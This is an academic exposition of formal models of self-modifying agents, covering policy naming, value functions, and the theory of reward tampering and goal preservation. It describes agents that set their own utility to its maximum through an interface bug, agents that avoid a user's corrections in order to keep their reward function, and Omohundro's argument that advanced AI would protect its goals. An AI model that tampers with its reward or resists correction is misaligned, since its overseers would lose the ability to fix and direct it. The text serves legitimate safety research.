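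$$Q(h,(a,c))=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[u(hae)+\gamma\,Q(hae,\,c(hae))\bigr].$$

Here $c(hae)$ is the pair that code $c$ returns after the history $hae$, so a code acts as a policy. The initial code returns the pair with the highest value. It uses its own belief and utility function for every future step, even if a later code would no longer use them.

Hibbard does without an executor and treats the successor directly as a function. What he calls a self-modifying policy function has the form $\pi:H\to A\times\Pi$, where $H$ is the set of histories, $A$ is the set of world actions and $\Pi$ is the set of self-modifying policy functions. If $\pi(h)=(a',\pi')$, the value of $\pi$ is

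$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),\qquad v(\pi,ha)=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,v(\pi,hae).$$

In the first equation, control passes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, and the second equation averages over percepts. Unlike the earlier $V$, this value includes the utility of the present history. That utility is the same for every policy, so it does not affect their ranking.

Hibbard's agent $\pi^*$ returns the pair $(a,\pi)$ with the highest $v(\pi,ha)$, and keeps itself if doing so is among the best options. He proves that, under certain assumptions, it always keeps itself. The definition makes sense only if $\pi^*$ belongs to the set $\Pi$ over which it maximises, so Hibbard allows $\Pi$ to be a set of programs or something else, as long as it contains $\pi^*$.

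In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent selects its next policy by name. The model adds a non-empty set $\mathcal{P}$ of policy names to the percepts and the world actions, whose set is now written $\check{\mathcal{A}}$. It also adds an interpreter $\iota$ that assigns a policy to each name. An action is a pair $(\check a,p)$ from $\mathcal{A}=\check{\mathcal{A}}\times\mathcal{P}$, and the next policy is $\iota(p)$. A natural choice for the names is the set of all finite strings of 0s and 1s, read as programs. Unlike Hibbard's histories, which contain only world actions and percepts, histories in this model include the names the agent selected, so a policy can react to earlier changes in the agent.

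All three formulations assume that the agent's next policy is exactly the one it selected. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and let the environment return the agent's next code.

### One run, step by step

Suppose an agent starts with policy $\pi_1$. On the empty history, $\pi_1$ returns $(\check a_1,p_2)$, and the environment sends back the percept $e_1$. From then on, $\pi_1$ has no influence unless a later policy selects it again. The next policy is $\pi_2=\iota(p_2)$, which acts on the history $\check a_1p_2e_1$ and returns $(\check a_2,p_3)$. After $e_2$, the policy $\pi_3=\iota(p_3)$ acts on $\check a_1p_2e_1\check a_2p_3e_2$, and so on.

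The name $p_2$ comes before $e_1$ in the history because the agent chooses its next policy before it sees the result of its world action. The choice of $\pi_2$ therefore cannot depend on $e_1$, but $\pi_2$ can respond to $e_1$ when it chooses its own world action and $\pi_3$.

A policy is non-modifying if, after every history, it returns its own name along with some world action. An agent that starts with a non-modifying policy keeps it forever. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the initial policy's name, the agent cannot change itself, and the model reduces to the ordinary one.

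What counts as a modification depends on what a policy receives as input. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring consider policies that receive only the latest percept and have limited time and memory for each step. Ordinary memory then requires self-modification, because such a policy can preserve an earlier percept only by writing it into the policy it selects next. If an agent needs to know on its third pull whether the first one paid, it must select one policy after a payout and a different one after a failure. In the other models, a single policy could get this information from the history.

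### Why an agent cannot select every policy

These definitions are circular. Policies are functions that return actions, but actions now contain policies, so neither set can be defined before the other.

Making the next policy part of the action causes a problem even for a policy that always keeps itself. Standard set theory represents a function as a set of input-output pairs. If $\pi(h)=(a,\pi)$, then $\pi$ would occur inside one of its own pairs, which the axiom of foundation rules out. Programs avoid the problem because a program can print a copy of its own text without containing itself. Names work for the same reason. A policy that keeps itself returns a label, and the interpreter separately records that the label refers to that policy.

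A second problem concerns size. Suppose that an agent could select any policy at all, so that $\mathcal{P}=\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the set of all functions from $(\check{\mathcal{A}}\times\Pi\times\mathcal{E})^*$ to $\check{\mathcal{A}}\times\Pi$. Fix one world action $\check a$ and one percept $e$. There is a different one-step history $\check a\pi e$ for each policy $\pi$, so there are at least $|\Pi|$ histories. With at least two world actions, a policy has at least two possible outputs after each of these histories, and therefore

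$$|\Pi|=\bigl|\check{\mathcal{A}}\times\Pi\bigr|^{\left|(\check{\mathcal{A}}\times\Pi\times\mathcal{E})^*\right|}\;\geq\;2^{|\Pi|}\;>\;|\Pi|.$$

The last step is Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members, even when the set is infinite. No set can be larger than itself, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that some policies must lack names.

The argument relies on histories that record the selected policies. In Hibbard's version they do not, so there are only countably many histories, and comparing sizes does not produce a contradiction. If there were as many labels as real numbers, every function from histories to pairs of a world action and a label could have its own label. But there are only countably many finite program texts, so if the labels are programs, most of these functions have no label.

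When histories do include names, it is easy to describe a policy that has no name. One example in the lever game is the contrary policy, which reads the name in the latest action, works out which lever the named policy would pull on the current history, and pulls the other one. If the contrary policy were itself named $d$, then after the history $(L,d)1$ it would have to pull the lever that it does not pull, which is impossible. Adding a new name for it would still leave a policy unnamed, because the larger set of names has its own contrary policy.

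The same construction shows that no algorithm can compute an interpreter that treats every program as a name and assigns a policy to each one, substituting a default action whenever the program fails to produce an output. If an algorithm could compute this interpreter's result for every name and history, a programmer could use it to write the contrary policy as a program. That program would then be a name for the contrary policy, which cannot have one. This is a reason for Orseau and Ring to use an imaginary executor, which must recognise when a code will never halt.

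Two-pull lever games show how quickly unnamed policies accumulate. With $N$ names, the agent has $2N$ actions, and there are $4N+1$ histories at which it may have to act (the empty one, and one for each combination of a first action and a percept). The number of policies is

$$(2N)^{4N+1}.$$

For $N=1$ this gives the familiar 32 policies. Two names give 262,144, and three give about 13 billion. Each new name makes one more policy available as a successor, but also adds a vast number of policies that have no name.

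### Beliefs and utilities that ignore the agent's changes

For a history $h$ that includes policy names, let $\check h$ be the same history with these names removed. The histories $(L,p)1$ and $(L,q)1$, for example, both become L1. Everitt and colleagues call a function modification-independent if it gives the same result for any two histories that differ only in policy names. They assume that the agent's belief and utility function both have this property.

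For the belief, this means that the agent's choice of successor affects the next percept only through the successor's later world actions. Everitt and colleagues describe this as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are somewhat protected from the environment. For the utility function, it means that the agent neither likes nor dislikes changes for their own sake. A designer could prevent harmful changes by assigning low utility to every change, but this would also discourage useful ones. Writing a utility function that permits only the useful changes may be hard.

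The survival agent in Orseau and Ring (2011) has a utility function without this property. The agent gets utility 1 at each step if its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. It would lose as much utility by adding a comment to its code as by replacing the code with something useless, even if the comment had no effect on its behaviour.

A policy may depend on the recorded names. The contrary policy, for example, gives different world actions after histories that differ only in a name.

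With a modification-independent belief and utility function, the paired equations for value become

$$Q(h(\check a,p))=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid\check h\check a)\,\bigl[u(\check h\check ae)+\gamma V^{\iota(p)}(h(\check a,p)e)\bigr],\qquad V^{\pi}(h)=Q(h\,\pi(h)).$$

The only substantial change is in the inner $V$, where the selected policy $\iota(p)$ replaces $\pi$. $Q$ no longer needs a policy superscript, because the action determines the next policy. Everitt and colleagues call these values realistic because they account for how a change of policy affects the agent's later actions.

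### Two levers and two policy names

Suppose the lever-pulling agent has two policy names. The name $p$ refers to "always left", and $q$ refers to "start left, then switch after a loss". Both policies are non-modifying and ignore earlier names. For instance, the policy $\iota(q)$ returns $(R,q)$ after either $(L,p)0$ or $(L,q)0$.

The agent now has four possible first actions. The earlier table of values gives the value of the second pull under each successor.

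| First action | Value after a payout | Value after a failure | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(L,p)$ | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| $(L,q)$ | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.112 |
| $(R,p)$ | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| $(R,q)$ | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.112 |

The value of $(R,p)$, for example, is $0.5\,(1+0.9\times0.32)+0.5\,(0+0.9\times0.68)=0.95$. The choice of lever makes no difference on the first pull, but selecting $q$ rather than $p$ raises the value by 0.162. The agent can compare the two successors with the same calculation it uses to compare the levers.

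Consider an initial policy $\pi_1$ that returns $(L,q)$ on the empty history and $(L,p)$ after every other history. The switching policy makes the second pull, so $\pi_1$'s own entries for that pull have no effect on the game. Because the switching policy moves to the right lever if the first pull fails, the value of $\pi_1$ is 1.112. Someone who read only the lever choices in $\pi_1$, which are all L, would take it for "always left" and value it at 0.95.

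### Every self-modifying policy matches an ordinary one

The ordinary switching policy produces the same sequence of pulls as starting with $\pi_1$ does. Everitt and colleagues show that for every self-modifying policy, there is an ordinary policy that takes the same world actions and has the same value. They call it the associated world policy, a function $\check\pi:(\check{\mathcal{A}}\times\mathcal{E})^*\to\check{\mathcal{A}}$ with no policy names in its input or output.

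We can find what $\check\pi$ does after a world history $\check a_1e_1\ldots\check a_te_t$ by replaying the run to restore the missing names. The first policy, $\pi_1=\pi$, returns a world action and a name $p_2$ on the empty history. If the world action differs from $\check a_1$, $\pi$ could not have produced this world history, and $\check\pi$ may do anything after it. If it matches, we insert $p_2$, apply $\pi_2=\iota(p_2)$ to $\check a_1p_2e_1$, and continue in the same way. The policies are deterministic, so each step supplies exactly one name, and the history can be completed in at most one way. We define $\check\pi$ to return the world action that the current policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, returns on the completed history.

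For $\pi_1$ in the lever game, this gives L on the empty history, L after L1 and R after L0. The entries for R1 and R0 are arbitrary because $\pi_1$ never pulls right first.

The proof that $\pi$ and $\check\pi$ have equal value has two steps. First, both give every world history the same probability. If a world history contains an action that the run would not have produced, its probability is zero in both cases. Otherwise, because the belief ignores names, its probability in both cases is

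$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho(e_k\mid\check h_{k-1}\check a_k).$$

Second, the utility function also ignores names, so the expected utility at each step is the same under $\pi$ as under $\check\pi$. Adding these expected utilities with weights $\gamma^{k-1}$ gives

$$V^{\pi}(\epsilon)=V^{\check\pi}(\epsilon).$$

Everitt and colleagues state this result for the start of a run. It also holds from any later history $h$, because the replay can begin at $h$ with $\pi$ in control.

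The survival agent shows why the result needs modification-independence. One code might always keep itself, while another replaces itself with a copy that has an extra comment. Both take the same world actions, so they can have the same associated world policy. But the first gets utility 1 at every step and the second gets 0, so no single value for that world policy could match both.

Orseau and Ring (2011) give an earlier, informal argument for a related conclusion. An agent that can work out what the best available code would do can take the same world actions itself, so it may never need to change its code. The argument assumes that the executor has unlimited computing power. A real agent might be too slow to imitate a more efficient successor.

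### A best policy exists once it has a name

Because of this equivalence, no self-modifying policy can have a higher value than the best world policy. A best world policy $\sigma$ exists by Lattimore and Hutter's compactness argument. Whether a self-modifying agent can do as well as $\sigma$ depends on which policies have names.

If the lever agent has only the name $p$, for "always left", then that policy determines the second pull regardless of what the agent does first. The agent can reach a value of at most 0.95, although the best world policy is worth 1.112. Giving the switching policy a name removes this loss.

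With infinitely many names, there may be no best policy at all. Suppose an agent can press a button or rest at each step, and that pressing has utility 1 and resting has utility 0. For each whole number $n\geq1$, let the name $p_n$ refer to a non-modifying policy that presses for the first $n$ steps of the run and rests afterwards. These are the only names. An agent that presses once and selects $p_n$ gets a value of

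$$1+0.9+\cdots+0.9^{n-1}=10\,(1-0.9^n).$$

This is about 6.5 for $n=10$ and about 9.9 for $n=50$. A larger $n$ is always better, and the value approaches 10 without reaching it. The policy that presses forever is worth exactly 10, but the agent has no name for it.

Everitt and colleagues solve this problem by adding a name. Take a new label $p^*$, define a policy by

$$\pi^*(h)=(\sigma(\check h),\,p^*),$$

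and let the interpreter assign $\pi^*$ to $p^*$. The definition is not circular, because $\pi^*$ returns only the label. It takes the same world actions as $\sigma$ and always selects itself, so it is non-modifying. It also ignores all earlier names, so it is modification-independent. Its associated world policy is $\sigma$, which means that it has the highest possible value after every history. In the button example, $\pi^*$ presses and selects $p^*$ at every step, for a value of 10.

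Adding $p^*$ to the list of successors also enlarges the set of actions, and with it the set of histories, so every policy that already had a name needs an output for histories that contain $p^*$. Everitt and colleagues keep the old assignments but do not specify these outputs. Any choice works, because no self-modifying policy in the enlarged model can be worth more than $\sigma$.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy has a name, but not that the name is a program an agent could run. If the names are programs and $\sigma$ is computable, there is a program for $\pi^*$. It computes the world action and prints its own text as the name of its successor, which is possible by Kleene's recursion theorem. If no program computes $\sigma$, as with AIXI, then no program can serve as a name for $\pi^*$. For the same reason, a set of ordinary programs cannot meet Hibbard's condition that $\Pi$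 must contain $\pi^*$ when his agent is uncomputable.

Everitt and colleagues also prove an existence theorem for agents that select their next utility function instead of their next policy. Each utility function then serves as a name, and the interpreter assigns it a policy that is optimal for it. The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists for every utility function, so every name refers to a policy. The optimal policy can keep itself by selecting the utility function it already has, so it needs no new name.

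A change of utility function can produce any change in world actions that a change of policy can. Selecting a utility function only gives access to policies that are optimal for some utility function, but every world policy is optimal for at least one. One is the function that gives utility 1 whenever the latest world action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. For example, "always left" is optimal for an agent that gets utility 1 for each pull on the left lever and doesn't care about payouts.

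These theorems show that at least one best policy never changes itself, but other best policies may. In the lever example, $\pi_1$ reaches the highest possible value from the start and replaces itself on its first action. Everitt and colleagues prove separately that if an agent's initial policy is optimal, every successor it actually selects also acts optimally.

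## Three ways to value a change, and what each leads to

In the previous lever calculation, the agent used its present utility function to judge each successor, and accounted for the successor making the second pull. An agent could instead judge the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, which gives it a reason to abandon its present goal. Or it could assume that its present policy will stay in control, which makes it indifferent to changes to itself, even ruinous ones. Everitt and colleagues compare value functions of all three kinds.

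### Actions that select a utility function

To let an agent change its goal, we can pair each world action with a utility function instead of a policy name. The action $(\check a,u')$ performs $\check a$ and gives the agent the utility function $u'$ from the next step on. The agent then follows a policy that is optimal for $u'$. If its current utility function is $u$, it keeps its goal by choosing $(\check a,u)$. As before, utility functions do not depend on the changes themselves.

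Selecting a utility function allows the same changes in behaviour as selecting a policy, because every world policy $\sigma$ is optimal for the function, described earlier, that gives utility 1 when the agent acts as $\sigma$ prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent with this function gets less than the maximum if it ever departs from $\sigma$, so selecting the function fixes what the successor will do. If the selected function is constant, every policy is optimal and the successor might do anything.

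### Whose utility and whose actions

Suppose an agent with utility function $u$ and policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ after history $h$, and that this action gives it the utility function $u'$ and the policy $\pi'$ from the next step on. If the agent can change only its policy, then $u'=u$. If it selects a utility function, then $\pi'$ is a policy that is optimal for $u'$. The hedonistic (he), ignorant (ig) and realistic (re) value functions are

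$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(ha)&=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid\check h\check a)\,\bigl[\,u'(\check h\check ae)+\gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(hae)\,\bigr],\\
Q_u^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(ha)&=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid\check h\check a)\,\bigl[\,u(\check h\check ae)+\gamma V_u^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(hae)\,\bigr],\\
Q_u^{\mathrm{re}}(ha)&=\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid\check h\check a)\,\bigl[\,u(\check h\check ae)+\gamma V_u^{\mathrm{re},\pi'}(hae)\,\bigr].
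\end{aligned}$$

In each case, $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the Q-value of the action that $\pi$ returns. The hedonistic function has $u'$ where the ignorant one has $u$, and the realistic function has $\pi'$ where the ignorant one has $\pi$. The subscript $u$ means that the same utility function applies at every later step.

Unrolling the recursions gives three expected discounted sums. The hedonistic sum scores each step with the utility function selected at that step, while the ignorant and realistic sums use $u$ throughout. The hedonistic and ignorant sums take every future action from $\pi$, whereas the realistic sum takes each action from the policy in control at that time.

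For ignorant and realistic agents, a new utility function matters only through the behaviour it causes, so changing the utility function is a special case of changing policy. For a hedonistic agent, the new function also changes how the same behaviour is scored.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its expected discounted utility under its original utility function, given the actions its successors actually take. At the start of a run, this is the realistic value by definition. Using this measure assumes that the original function expresses what the designer wanted.

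### A hedonistic agent sets its utility to 1

Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the utility function that gives 1 to every history. Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy that always selects $\mathbf{1}$ is optimal for the hedonistic value function, whatever world actions it takes. The agent then uses $\mathbf{1}$ to score every step, so the value after any history is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible (10 for $\gamma=0.9$).

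A policy can reach this value only if every step is certain to have utility 1. Keeping the agent's original function forever is strictly worse than switching, unless that function already guarantees utility 1 at every step. The proof doesn't depend on which policy the agent expects to follow. Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds for a hedonistic agent that foresees its successor's actions.

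An agent that plays chess through a text interface illustrates the theorem. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and on whether the agent or its opponent has just won. The agent's utility function returns the latest reward, and the designer expects the agent to look for good moves. But a bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that makes its utility function always return 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command and then has no reason to play well.

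A realistic agent would reject the command even if it knew about the bug, because a successor satisfied with any move would win fewer games. This reasoning applies only to changes to the agent's utility function. The agent might still tamper with its percepts by altering the chess program to send high rewards for lost games.

A hedonistic agent's behavior after the change is less certain. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility and could be hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. We can't tell from the theorem which case would occur, because in their model only the agent can change its utility function.

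### An ignorant agent is indifferent between successors

Take two policies $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ that differ only in which successor they select after a history $h$. Suppose that the belief, the utility function and all the policies are modification-independent. Everitt and colleagues prove that

$$V_u^{\mathrm{ig},\tilde\pi}(h)=V_u^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h).$$

Both policies take the same world action after $h$. The belief does not depend on the successor's name, so each possible next percept has the same probability and utility in both cases. The ignorant value function is then calculated as if $\pi$ or $\tilde\pi$ continues to act, instead of the selected successor. These two policies agree on all longer histories, and neither depends on the name in the record, so the rest of the sum is also the same.

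The equality holds even if one of the successors is useless. For example, the button-pressing agent from earlier, which gets utility 1 for pressing and 0 for resting, could have a policy that presses at every step and always selects a successor that rests forever. The ignorant value of this policy is 10, the highest possible, but the agent presses once, hands over control to the successor and gets a total utility of 1.

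A rule to keep the present policy when there is a tie would prevent this, but it would not help if the damaging action gave more immediate utility. Suppose that pressing gently has utility 0.9, while pressing hard has utility 1 but breaks the agent, which can only rest afterwards. An ignorant agent expects to press hard at every step, for a value of 10. It gets only 1, while pressing gently at every step would have given it 9.

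Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself typically build ignorant agents. "Ignorant" describes the value function. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could model self-modification accurately and still maximise the ignorant value.

### All three agents at the levers

Suppose the lever agent follows the switching policy and can do one of three things with its first pull. It can keep its utility function and select either $q$, the name of the switching policy, or $p$, the name of "always left". Or it can adopt a utility function that gives 1 to each of the two pulls whatever happens. The value functions score these options as follows.

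| Change made with the first pull | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select $q$ | 1.112 | 1.112 | 1.112 |
| Select $p$ | 1.112 | 1.112 | 0.95 |
| Set utility to 1 | 1.9 | 1.112 | 0.788 to 1.112 |

The hedonistic score of 1.9 is $1+0.9$, a utility of 1 for each pull with the second discounted to 0.9. It would be 10 if the new utility function gave 1 forever. If the utility function doesn't change, the hedonistic and ignorant scores are the same, because both are calculated assuming that the switching policy will make the second pull.

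The realistic scores are also the agent's expected discounted payouts, measured by its original utility function. An ignorant agent may select $p$ expecting 1.112 but get 0.95. The payout after a change to constant utility depends on how the successor chooses between levers it values equally. If it switches levers after a payout and stays after a failure, the total is $0.5+0.9\times0.32=0.788$.

### Heinisch's agents with changing goals

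In 2012, Anja Heinisch had drawn similar distinctions in *Universal agents and utility functions*. She imagined an agent whose current goal appears on a screen and may change. Agent 1 pursues the goal on the screen now and acts as if it will always pursue that goal. Agent 2 anticipates changes and maximises the utility shown at each step. Agent 3 judges everything by the last utility function it will have.

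She tested them on the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment by Orseau and Ring in which an agent can have maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same default action. Agent 3 accepts, because its final utility function gives every outcome maximal utility. Agent 1 sees almost no difference between accepting and refusing, so its choice depends on whether its present goal happens to refer to the change.

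Agent 2 accepts if the loss by its present standard is smaller than the later gain. In the lever game, suppose the agent loses its first pull by accepting but gets utility 1 for the second. Accepting is then worth $0.9$ and refusing $1.112$, so it refuses. If the promised utility of 1 continued forever, accepting would be worth 9. Everitt's hedonistic agent doesn't face this trade-off, because its new utility function already applies to the step on which it makes the change.

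Heinisch rejected Agent 3 because it would take any opportunity to set its own utility to the maximum, and Agent 1 because it plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take. That left Agent 2, and she invited readers to find its flaws. Its main flaw, described by the hedonistic theorem, is that if it can choose its later goals freely, it chooses goals that anything satisfies.

A two-step example from the comments on her essay illustrates a better option. An agent sends either A or B at each step. Its current utility function assigns 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB. Between the steps, a program swaps the values of AA and AB, so the agent will send B on the second step whatever it sent on the first.

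Agent 1 sends A to get 10 but ends up with AB, which is worth −1 by its original standard. Agent 2 also sends A, because AB will be worth 10 once its values change. An agent that keeps its present standard but foresees the change sends B and gets 1. A reader proposed such an agent as "Agent 4" and observed that it would refuse the Simpleton Gambit. The reader compared it to a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, that use game theory with each other. Agent 4 makes the same two choices as the realistic agent.

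### The same distinctions in causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) restates these distinctions with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the agent's decisions, the rewards it maximises and other events, with arrows showing direct influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a directed path leads from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward, though it may still have no such reason when a path exists.

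In their model, the reward at step $t$ is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ describes the reward function installed at that time. Both the agent's actions and a user's corrections can change $\Theta_t$. The agent's first action can therefore affect a later reward by changing the reward function, along the path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$. A standard reinforcement learner maximises the sum of these rewards, so it may have a reason to tamper with the reward function, as the hedonistic agent does.

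The remedy, called current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function), is to score all future states with $\Theta_k$, the reward function installed when the agent makes its decision at step $k$. A later reward function then no longer affects the score directly, but it can still affect what the agent does. One version of the agent takes this into account, so the path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$ gives it a reason to preserve its reward function. Another version plans as if it would choose all later actions by its present reward function. For this version, no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to its rewards, so it has no reason to change or protect its reward function.

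Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call these versions "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. The various names correspond roughly as follows.

| Standard for judging the future | Later actions assumed to come from | Name in 2016 | Heinisch's essay and its comments | Causal diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utility function of the time | Present policy or successor | Hedonistic | Agent 2 | Standard learner |
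| The present utility function | Present policy | Ignorant | Agent 1 | TI-ignoring |
| The present utility function | Successor | Realistic | Agent 4 | TI-considering |

The diagrams also divide modification-independence into three assumptions. The installed reward function must not affect the world directly, it must not carry information about how the world will develop, and the reward for a state must not depend on which reward function is installed at that point. Each assumption can fail; for example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, or to learn something useful from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have the second motive, because it assumes it won't observe later reward functions.

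Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

An optimal standard learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. An optimal TI-ignoring agent doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended.

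Ignorant planning works best here because indifference to change is useful when the change is a correction, though it is dangerous when the change is damage. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting users change it.

They also describe agents that avoid this choice by treating the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function. If such an agent trusts the user, it visits the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. This approach depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about how corrections relate to what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it cannot check those assumptions against them.

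### The whisky-and-gold test

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested in *AI Safety Gridworlds* whether learning algorithms take a harmful change to themselves into account. They placed an agent in a small grid containing a piece of gold and a flask of whisky. Reaching the gold gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, and each step gives a reward of −1. Drinking the whisky gives a reward of 5 but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it acts randomly most of the time and has difficulty reaching the gold. The best plan is therefore to walk around the flask. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

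The researchers compared two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning program. The versions differ in how they estimate the value of an action that leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. Q-learning moves its estimate towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which assumes that the best action will follow. Sarsa moves its estimate towards $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that actually follows. After a million steps of training, the Q-learning version drank the whisky and the Sarsa version avoided it.

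Q-learning acts here like an ignorant agent offered a bonus for damaging itself. It values the state after drinking as if it could still walk straight to the gold, so drinking the whisky seems to gain five points and lose nothing. Leike and colleagues had Rainbow look only one step ahead in each update, because with three steps it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. They also trained a third program, A2C, on their other grids, but the whisky test doesn't apply to it because it doesn't use an exploration rate of this kind.

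They attributed the difference to whether the algorithm was off-policy or on-policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning learn about the best policy while following another, whereas on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation is wrong. They repeated the test on a smaller grid, where the random actions after drinking tended to lead away from the gold, and compared two on-policy versions of Sarsa. "Virtual Sarsa" updates its estimates with an action drawn from the intended policy, while "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action the agent actually carried out.

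Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, as Q-learning did. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid it, and so did an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by the total reward they collect. The result depended on whether the algorithm's objective included the interference with the agent's actions, which the value functions represent as the difference between $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Langlois and Everitt add that Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it chose instead of the random one that replaced it, because the drunkenness would then look like a property of the environment, which Q-learning takes into account.

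Language models have since done well on this grid without training on it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the grid and a list of actions, but no description of the rewards or dangers. Average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, against an estimated maximum of about 45. Since the highest average exceeds that estimate, we can't tell from the scores alone whether every run avoided the whisky.

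Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, got a different result by describing the whisky only as an item worth 5 points. With fixed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash took the item and scored about 1, while the safe route would have scored 44. When the models could review three attempts and rewrite their own instructions, both learned to avoid the item after one round, even if they saw only their rewards and no danger warnings. They could not foresee the loss of control before their first attempts because the description had not mentioned it.

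## Why an agent that foresees its changes keeps its goal

A realistic agent judges every successor by the utility function it has now. A successor with different goals will usually do less to achieve the current ones, so the agent counts the change as a loss. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would therefore protect their utility functions from modification. In an example from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a malicious arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against what it wanted before the change.

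Omohundro allowed three exceptions, in which an agent might have reason to change its utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for each moment at which its stored utility function has the value zero. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent does better by deleting parts it expects never to use. An agent in a conflict might make itself want revenge even at a loss to itself, and reveal this to deter its opponent. The assumptions of the two formal versions of the argument exclude such cases.

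### Hibbard's proof by contradiction

Hibbard's agent $\pi^*$ returns the pair of world action and next policy with the highest value $v$. In Proposition 4, Hibbard states that $\pi^*$ selects itself after every history. He assumes that the discount factor $\gamma$ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that $\pi^*$ changes policy only for a strict improvement.

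Suppose the proposition is false. Then after some history $h$, there is a world action $a'$ and a different policy $\pi'$ that together beat keeping $\pi^*$ with any world action, including $a'$ itself:

$$v(\pi',ha')>v(\pi^*,ha').$$

Each side is an average over the next percept $e$, with the same probabilities $\rho(e\mid ha')$. One average can exceed the other only if the value being averaged is higher for at least one percept. For such a percept $e$, the history $h'=ha'e$ satisfies $v(\pi',h')>v(\pi^*,h')$.

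After $h'$, let $\pi'$ return the pair $(b,\tau)$ and $\pi^*$ the pair $(b^*,\tau^*)$. By the definition of $v$, each side is now $u(h')$ plus $\gamma$ times the value of the pair. Subtracting $u(h')$ and dividing by $\gamma$ gives

$$v(\tau,h'b)>v(\tau^*,h'b^*).$$

But $\pi^*$ always returns the pair with the highest value, so no other pair can beat $(b^*,\tau^*)$. This contradiction proves the proposition.

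The first inequality follows from the rule about strict improvement. If the environment could read the program, the two averages might have different percept probabilities, and if it could write to the program, the selected policy might not be the one that takes over. The constant discount factor ensures that the agent ranks pairs after $h'$ just as it did when looking ahead from $h$. Without it, the agent might have a reason to restrict what its later self can do, as agents with inconsistent discounting do.

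Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its belief under the proposition. It improves its predictions by looking back at the percepts it has received, and its existing policy already includes this learning. It cannot recognise a better belief by looking forward, because it would have to use its present belief to make the comparison.

The proposition depends heavily on the tie rule. Everitt and colleagues observe that the proposition also holds for ignorant agents, because the rule makes such an agent keep its policy even though it is indifferent between successors. The proposition therefore shows that one optimal policy never modifies itself, but other optimal policies might.

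### Every optimal policy chooses good successors

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers all optimal policies and lets them break ties in any way. Suppose that the belief and the utility function $u$ are modification-independent, and that the initial policy $\pi_1$ has a name $p_1$ and is optimal for the realistic value function at every history. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy in control at step $t$, and let $h$ be any history that the agent's actual choices can have produced by then. The theorem states that

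$$Q_u^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h))=Q_u^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

In other words, whichever policy is in control acts as well as the original one would have, by the original utility function.

The first step of the proof is to show that the highest achievable value after a history does not depend on the policy names in it. As shown earlier, there is an optimal policy that always keeps itself and ignores names, so its future actions depend only on the world history $\check h$. The percept probabilities and utilities also depend only on $\check h$, by modification-independence, so the policy's value does too. Every other optimal policy has the same value, which we can write $V^*(\check h)$.

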